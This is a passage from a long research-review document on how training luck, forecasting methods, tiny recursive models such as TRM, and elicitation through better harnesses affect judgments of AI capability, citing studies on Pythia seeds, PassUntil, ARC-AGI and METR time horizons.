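4. They replaced the patterns of the most helpful heads, up to 16, all at once.

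Replacing heads in the earlier copy recovered most of the difference between the two copies, although nothing else in it had changed. On the copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair that forms an induction head. Replacing more heads helped more, so the skill was not located in any single head.

The earlier copy could evidently use the right information once something directed it there. But the result is modest, because in most of these tasks the answer is already in the prompt, so a pattern that points to the right token nearly supplies the answer. The researchers also chose the heads using the same prompt they then used to measure the improvement, and they made the skill appear only one saved copy earlier.

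Their experiment with the artificial task of producing 16 bits from 16 others is more convincing because they changed the training itself. When each output bit depended on eight input bits instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention toward the right bits during training, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Learning which bits to attend to was clearly the hard part of this task, and networks trained from different seeds learned them in different orders.

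### Why larger networks might be luckier

Adding attention heads improved learning on this task, even when the heads were small enough that the network got no wider. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give more chances of finding it. If they are right, a large network succeeds partly for the same reason as a weak model given many attempts, but its attempts run in parallel during training.

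Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, provides some independent support. He trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks and measured how long each run took to learn them. On the easiest tasks, the runs took almost equally long, and the number of attention heads made little difference. On the hardest tasks, the learning times varied almost like waiting times in radioactive decay, where an atom's age does not affect how soon it is likely to decay. Doubling the number of heads on these tasks cut the wait by somewhat more than half.

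This may also explain why luck played so little part in the sparse parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, where every training step provided a little feedback. When training provides almost no feedback until several parts of a circuit happen to fit together, the time this takes depends on luck. Dong's tasks are small and artificial, so it is uncertain which of these two cases is closer to how real language models learn most skills.

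Dong nevertheless rejects the claim that timing is random. He predicted when six Pythia models would develop induction heads from an earlier change inside them, with a median error of 5%. He calls this a direct counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues, but it doesn't contradict their main finding. Five of his six test models were versions trained on slightly different data and the sixth was larger, so he did not compare ten seeds of the same model. When a skill arrives can also depend on the seed and still be predictable once training is under way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did make forecasts for individual seeds of small models, and all 15 test runs acquired the skill within the predicted 300-step window.

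### How much do ordinary models vary?

Most of the Pythia runs used by Baherwani's team come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same models. Across 50 runs, average scores on standard benchmarks differed little between models of the same size. Only two runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked suddenly.

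The models' individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and fully trained models of the same size scored about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, this would mean that two models gave the same answer to about five questions in eight. Two models can therefore have the same average score while getting different questions right.

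The two sets of results are compatible because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions that depend on many skills. One run's bad luck on some skills tends to cancel its good luck on others, which can't happen when a test measures only one skill.

Other work with repeated runs suggests that luck matters most for skills that a model can only just learn:

- Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point with each of three seeds. Even very small models learn this skill.
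- *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 grammatical patterns in models trained on 96 different setups, with three seeds for each. Most results hardly depended on the seed. The patterns with the largest differences tended to be ones that the models had learned poorly.
- In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the time at which models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps among three seeds. Easy tasks still came early and hard ones late in every run.
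- Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds. The predictions drifted apart early in training, even as every model improved. In larger models they slowly became more alike again, but in the smallest they never did.

Three seeds are too few to reliably find an occasional failure. If one run in ten fails to learn a skill, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

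A run can also lose a skill it has learned. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters each and found that one of the two unusual runs lost much of its ability to handle grammatical agreement late in training. The other kept the skill, although the mechanism behind it was temporarily disrupted.

There is little evidence for larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores on several benchmarks varied greatly with the seed, even when every run used the same data in the same order and only the starting parameters differed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten models with seven billion parameters but did not release the copies saved during training. These models are small by 2026 standards,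 and their training was short.

### Judging a size of model from one run

A single failed run is almost no evidence about other runs of the same size. If one run lacks a skill, the share of runs that would learn it could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. If ten runs all lack it, the share could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, but the true success rate could be as low as 74%.

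Luck in training also lasts, unlike luck in sampling. A network that has learned the right rule for questions will keep succeeding, while one of the same size that has learned the wrong rule will keep applying it. The successful network got the ability by luck, but its good answers are not flukes. It is not a weak system at that task by the definition used here, even if most networks of its size are.

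A developer could take advantage of this by training many small models and keeping the best. If 20% of runs learn a skill, 14 runs give a 96% chance that at least one does. Training the addition network 14 times would take at most 84 hours on one graphics processor. The developer would need to test the models on longer problems than those in training, because all the runs may look equally good on problems of familiar length.

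The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a company finds that one model lacks a dangerous skill, it cannot assume that a model retrained with a new seed will also lack it, even if nothing else changes. The seed is no longer a source of doubt once a model is released, because every user gets the result of the same training run and testers can examine that model directly.

So far, researchers have seen this kind of luck mainly in counting, copying, grammar and answer formats. Planning requires many skills at once, which could make luck more important or less. If a plan requires five skills, and a run has an independent 80% chance of learning each one, only about a third of runs will learn all five. If one skill can substitute for another, most runs may still be able to plan, using different skills. Nobody has trained enough copies of a capable model to find out which case is closer to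 the truth.

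## Attempts to predict new abilities in advance

Testing more models, or scoring them more finely, often turns a jump into a smooth curve. But that curve may still have been impossible to predict. Suppose three models of increasing size take a 100-question test and get 0, 0 and 1 right. Their true success rates might be 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, or they might be 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. These scores give little evidence about which is right. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate with each size, a model two sizes larger will score about 50% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

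Forecasting is a stricter test than fitting a curve to past results, because a forecaster has to choose a formula and a metric before seeing the outcome and can't try different ones until one fits.

Forecasting an ability is much easier once it has begun to appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI made this kind of forecast for GPT-4 using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Snell and colleagues worked on the harder problem of predicting when an ability will appear while every available model still performs close to random guessing.

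### Fine-tuning a small model to bring the jump forward

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models begin to beat guessing at a higher (worse) loss than models that only see a few solved examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began. Their method runs this trend in reverse:

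1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in training, and fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve to how this point moves as the number of examples, D, shrinks. They used E = k(log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which the rise begins and the other letters are constants to fit.
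4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, making forecasts from only the 3-billion-parameter version and checking them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers also measured how far ahead they could forecast by leaving out the most advanced copies. They could forecast the rise using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power it required on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks.

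The target of 0.1 is fairly generous. In a separate forecast for Meta's Llama 2, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. These forecasts were also not blind, because they compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks they used to judge the method.

The three Llama 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16% on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

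It is also unclear why the method works. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that the model already has or speeds up learning that would otherwise have come later.

### Counting very rare successes

If an emergent ability begins as an occasional lucky success, researchers could measure how often those successes occur and extrapolate the trend. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem until it succeeds once or twice, or reaches a limit of up to about 100,000 attempts. If it needs K attempts to get r successes, its estimated success rate is r/K.

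Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They assumed that the success rate for a model with N parameters follows the formula e^(−cN^(−α)). The formula comes from the way errors compound over tokens, which can also make exact-match scores jump. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then used it to forecast the results of the largest.

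| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Short programming problems, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the last two abilities would usually have looked absent. The forecasts are good, though only the best of them, which was off by 0.05%, appears in the abstract. That match must be partly luck, because estimates based on one or two successes per problem typically vary by much more than 0.05%. These estimates are also too high on average. If a model's true success rate is 10% and testers stop at the first success, the average estimate is about 26%, because a success on the first try counts as 100%. This bias affects both the forecast and the measured result, so it doesn't explain the match, but it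 makes the figures unreliable as success rates.

The forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much computing power. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any real skill.

The formula failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, the success rate grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to judge.

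Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits the rest. The need for several steps therefore doesn't explain this acceleration. They suggest that a model contains two circuits for the task, one of which is worse in small models but improves faster with size. A forecaster who saw only the other circuit at work would underestimate larger models. A curve based on this idea fits better, but it has more adjustable numbers and was fitted after the fact. Hu and colleagues say that they cannot yet predict such tasks.

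### Predicting one score from others

Training a series of models is expensive, but hundreds of public models already exist. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark scores for 77 of them, from 21 families. Three summary numbers, each a weighted combination of scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, which measures a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

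Ruan and colleagues then used these numbers to predict performance on four other tasks, all from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted S-shaped curves to 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted where the stronger models would succeed, and were much more accurate than curves based on computing power. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

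This is good evidence that the apparent jumps were smooth curves with too few points on them. The method is more limited as a way to forecast, because it needs the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so someone has to train the model first. It can then predict that a model this good at general knowledge and programming will probably be able to unscramble words. It also needs some weaker models that have begun to do better than guessing. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts of how models perform as agents looked accurate too, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

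### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many of the benchmarks in this debate are multiple-choice. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why scores on such benchmarks are hard to predict. They examined five model families on twelve benchmarks, one question at a time.

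The score starts as the probability that the model assigns to the right answer among everything it could write. On a set of science questions, this probability rose reliably with computing power. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, where 1 would mean that more computing power always helped. Next, the test discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. After that step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

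Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 8% and 10%. The larger model is four times as likely to write the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The Brier score can make jumps disappear, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

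### Later tests of forecasting methods

Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), rechecked 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. The 61% that failed is not a count of emergent abilities, because it includes tasks on which scores never rose suddenly.

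The results also depended on seemingly minor details. Scores on one test of common sense improved steadily in one research team's experiments but went up and down in another's, partly because the teams offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues took all their data from two existing projects, which may share biases, but their examples still show that a trend from one setup may not hold in another.

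Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had a more modest aim. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models beat at a given amount of computing power. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. However, an error of two points could mean that twice as many models as expected beat the curve. The curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept beating the curve because developers had found better ways to train models of the same size.

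A newer approach measures partial progress on a task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. The researchers used such measures to forecast a training run's accuracy at 18 times as much computing power, with about half the error of existing methods. This is further ahead than Snell and colleagues forecast, but the two results are not directly comparable, because Snell and colleagues were predicting when models would first beat guessing.

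Loss may also predict new abilities better than Lourie and colleagues' results suggest, provided that developers don't change the training text. Du and colleagues' models fit this pattern, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work that extends it to different model designs. However, developers often change their training text.

### A warning sign inside the model

The methods described so far predict what a larger or better-trained model will do. Howe instead tried to predict when a model would learn to copy repeated text during one particular training run. Models do this with induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. Howe used that earlier head as the warning sign.

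Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the head in the earlier layer formed first, typically 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Ranking the runs by when this head formed gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by when they learned to copy. A rule based on the loss curve ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

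Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the forecast was correct for all 15 of the remaining runs. A forecaster who knew only the usual range would have needed a window of about 1,750 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new kinds of runs:

- With a wider network and less repetition in the text, it was right in ten runs out of ten.
- With a different artificial language, it was right in nine out of ten.

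A useful alarm must also stay silent when the ability won't appear. Howe therefore trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these runs.

But this language was an easy case, because the earlier head was useful only for copying. Howe designed another language in which the head also helped with ordinary prediction, and removed the repetition from ten runs. The alarm went off in all ten, although none of the models could learn to copy. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms on those ten runs and typically warned 1,900 steps ahead in runs that did learn.

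The 975-step figure didn't hold up either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the gap between the head and the ability more than doubled. The alarm's relative timing stayed fairly constant, at about 84% of the way to the ability. A rule based on this proportion passed a third blind test, with five correct forecasts out of five, but its forecasts are less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the new window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, about four times as wide as the old one.

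Howe reports failures as well as successes, which makes the successes more believable. In separate experiments, one internal signal seemed to predict grokking 34,200 training steps in advance, but a follow-up showed that it had mostly been responding to Howe's own changes to the training.

The experiment shows that a sudden ability can be predicted in a single run, but only for one simple ability that researchers already understood. Nobody knows what forms inside a model shortly before it learns to deceive people or design a weapon. The developer of a very large model also usually has only one training run, without spare runs to calibrate an alarm or blocked runs to check for false alarms.

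### How forecasts of the best models have fared

People who forecast overall AI progress rarely look inside models. They extend trends or use their judgment, and in the past two years they have mostly underestimated progress.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026.

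Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

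These misses are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, revenue and programming will all be too low. One period of fast progress also can't show that the same forecasters will be too cautious next time.

### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

Progress can be surprising even if it is continuous. It is fast if it takes little time, and discontinuous if it skips the levels in between. A score that goes from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months has risen fast, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it jumped. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by about 61% every month, the score would have risen by the same amount without gaining more than about 12 percentage points in any month.

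Forecasters can also go wrong when a smooth trend changes slope. One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. For models from 2024 and 2025, the estimate was about three and a half months. Over two years, the horizon would grow to about 11 times its length at the first rate and about 116 times at the second, so a forecast based on the older rate would be too low by a factor of more than ten, even though the trend had no sudden jump.

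Even loss, usually the smoothest measure, has changed slope. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

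gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of research and unused computing power. This may explain the change, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is right. If it is, the slow trend before 2026 was partly due to one company's difficulties, and the fast one may not last.

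Something similar may explain an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. One of its four measures showed no change, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that both companies benefited from the same training method at different times. Someone who tracked only the world's best model might count this as two separate accelerations.

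A perfect forecast of loss would have missed much of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the usual loss figure is measured before that stage of training, so it cannot include what the model learns there.

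This matters because OpenAI has proposed using loss as a safety limit. Under the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would agree not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

Smooth progress gives people time to react only if they measure it often enough. On the imagined FrontierMath curve, testing the best model every six months would have produced scores of 5%, 48% and 94%. Monthly tests would have added about ten scores in between.

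## Small models in use: strong results and what produced them

Small models have also beaten expectations, and their developers often publish enough detail to show how. For example, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters and outscored some of the largest language models of its day on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

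Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver gets two tries to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
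| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

### How a tiny network gets a deep computation

TRM starts with a rough answer and repeatedly improves it. It works with the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes:

1. The network updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the notes so far.
2. It then updates the answer once, using the notes.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes one round.
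4. It runs up to 16 rounds, each starting from the answer and notes that the previous round left.

That comes to 336 passes through the same two layers, which makes the computation as deep as a 672-layer network's. TRM has few parameters but does a lot of computation with each one. During training, it is corrected after every round, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has.

Jolicoeur-Martineau arrived at TRM's design through experiment, not by accident or by deriving it from theory. She started from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier brain-inspired system with 27 million parameters in two networks. She simplified it and measured the effect of each change on very hard Sudoku puzzles. HRM solved 55.0% of them and TRM solved 87.4%. TRM's score fell to 82.4% with two separate networks instead of one, and to 79.5% with four layers instead of two and fewer repetitions.

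She was surprised that a smaller network did better. She suspects that larger networks memorize too much when they have only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, but says she has no theory to support this. So she chose the goal deliberately but found many of the details by trial and error. The network's ability to solve Sudoku is not a fluke, because the test contained about 423,000 new puzzles.

### What produced the ARC-AGI scores

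TRM's training data includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers it will have to give. Each puzzle has an identification code, and TRM learns which rule goes with which code. When it answers, its input doesn't include the example pairs, whereas a language model is given them in its prompt.

HRM uses the same scheme. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested how much it matters by training HRM only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%. Most of its score therefore came from training on the particular puzzles in the test.

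In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the wrong codes, and its score fell from 40% to zero. The drop is less serious than it sounds, because the code is TRM's only link to the examples. Using a wrong code is like giving a person the final grid with the examples from another puzzle. But the result still shows that this TRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

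Training on the test puzzles' examples may be enough without TRM's special design. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on similar data for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM.

Altered copies of the puzzles also help. TRM trains on about 1,000 versions of each puzzle, with the colors swapped or the grid rotated, reflected or shifted. To answer, it solves 1,000 versions, reverses the changes and picks the most common result. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that this voting raised the score from 29.25% to 40%. In HRM, the copies mattered more for training than for voting, and 30 copies per puzzle came within 4% of the best result.

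The value of repeated passes depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, Roye-Azar and colleagues got 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% at the end, so the later steps added little. Repetition may still matter during training. When ARC Prize trained HRM with many rounds of refinement but allowed only one at test time, the model scored over 15 percentage points higher than a version trained with one round.

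The extra rounds help directly on Sudoku. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) tested a simplified version of TRM called STRM. STRM solved 85.1% of the puzzles with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. Sudoku presumably benefits more because filling in one cell often makes the next one solvable.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared recursive models with a network that makes no repeated passes. That network scored far below the recursive model TRM on Sudoku (18.3% against 87.4%), but the gap was smaller on ARC-AGI-1 (33.5% against 44.6%).

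### TRM's successors

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won first place in the paper awards of a 2025 competition, and many researchers have since tried to improve on it. Shakhvalieva and colleagues built a model with 13.6 million parameters that scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. They limited how much each pass can change the notes, which makes a long series more stable. STRM scored 50.0% and 8.3% on the same two tests. Its gain over TRM on ARC-AGI-2 is half a percentage point, or less than one puzzle out of 120.

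*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a somewhat larger model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored much higher, reaching 35.69% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The winning entry scored 91.25% on a private set of puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Some of the top entries ran large models on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a language model with 176 billion parameters and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four low-power graphics cards. Storing that many parameters takes about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but about 66 at three bits. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored others at three bits and retrained it to limit the damage. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to solve each puzzle, and a further step revised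 their answers. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

### A high score on a narrow test

Each TRM is specialized. The design that solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles scored 0% on large mazes. Another design solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles.

The skill can also be narrow within a task. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained models to fill in the missing operators in a calculation, given the numbers and the result. TRM got 98.8% right when the result was between 0 and 101, as in training, but 36.2% when it was between 102 and 201. Their own model got 71.2% on the larger results. But they trained eight versions and highlighted the one that did best on the larger results, so that figure is probably a little high. A developer who tested only results in the training range would have picked the version that scored 99.6% there,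 which got only 17.9% on the larger ones.

Published scores also depend on when training stops. Glass and colleagues trained TRM on Sudoku with two random seeds. At their best, the two runs scored 88.4% and 88.1%, but by the end of training their scores had fallen to 70.0% and 84.6%. Reporting only the score of the best saved copy hides this decline.

Differences in data can matter even more. Another successor, the Recursive Stem Model, had a published Sudoku score of 97.5% after its developer trained it on 3.8 million different puzzles. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the usual 1,000, its best score was about 20%. They were testing a competitor's model and may not have found its best settings, but a gap that large probably comes mainly from the data.

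Errors in training data can also make a model look weaker than it is. TRM's training data for mazes included rotated and reflected copies of each maze and its shortest path. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the test accepts only the one that a tie-breaking rule selects. A rotated path often breaks that rule, so much of the training data contradicted the test. After Glass and colleagues corrected the paths, TRM's best score was 94.5%, up from the published 85.3%.

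The best-known results are also selected from many attempts. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the 2026 competitions. Using private puzzles removes much of the luck from the final ranking, but the winners don't show how often a small model does well, and papers rarely describe the failures.

### How fast small language models catch up

Results from small models specialized for puzzles are weak evidence of how well general-purpose models perform, which researchers track separately. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

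More recent figures cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and can be very large. Epoch AI reports that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, argues that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the true lag is closer to eight months.

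*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures progress per parameter. It uses a set of reference models to estimate how performance rises with size, then calculates how large a reference model would have to be to match a newer one. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its "capability density" is 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every three months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives the figure as 3.3 months, based on 29 models.

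At that rate, density grows about twelvefold in a year. Performance that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 8 billion a year from now. After three years it would take only 52 million, which seems far too few to store the information in a large model, so the trend will presumably slow. Tuning models for benchmarks would inflate the measured density.

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. This is a rough check on the gains from smaller models, because better hardware and competition between companies account for part of the drop.

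This kind of catching up is mostly deliberate. Developers choose better training text, train small models for longer and train them on the outputs of larger models. It still matters for judging weak systems, because a model that runs on a home computer may, in a year or so, have an ability that only the largest models have today.

### Getting more out of a model that already exists

A model can also improve after release through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training to bring out what a trained model can do.

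In 2023, Tom Davidson and others estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to match the gains from such techniques. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved results on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

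Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026. It consists of simple video games with no stated rules or goal. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many a person needs on their first play. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory.

| Model | Simpler setup | Better setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.4% |
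| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The rows come from different teams and sets of games, so they are useful for comparing setups but not models. The Opus figures are from NVIDIA (2026), which built its own agent system around the model. Faisal reports the Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra figures, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) reports the GPT-6 Astra figures.

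Much of the difference seems to come from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model in the standard setup can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The better setup for the GPT-6 models and Gemini also preserves their reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning and the other condensed long histories. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

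Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* and got the 95.4% in the table. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They left the model's parameters unchanged, but they reran every game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the better result. Part of the gain came from these second attempts, but they alone are unlikely to have raised the score from 13% to 95%.

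GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed at these games with the simpler software and usually succeeded with the better software. A test score, like the 3/n bound on a run of failures, therefore describes the model and its setup together.

Games are a favorable case because each action gives the model feedback and a program of the rules is easy to check. Elicitation probably helps less on tasks where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one. Teams are also more likely to publish large gains than small ones. But anyone who relies on a model being weak has to worry about the best technique, even if nobody has invented it yet.

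Developers can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw access to it if a new technique makes it dangerous, but they can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### Training compute as a sign of danger

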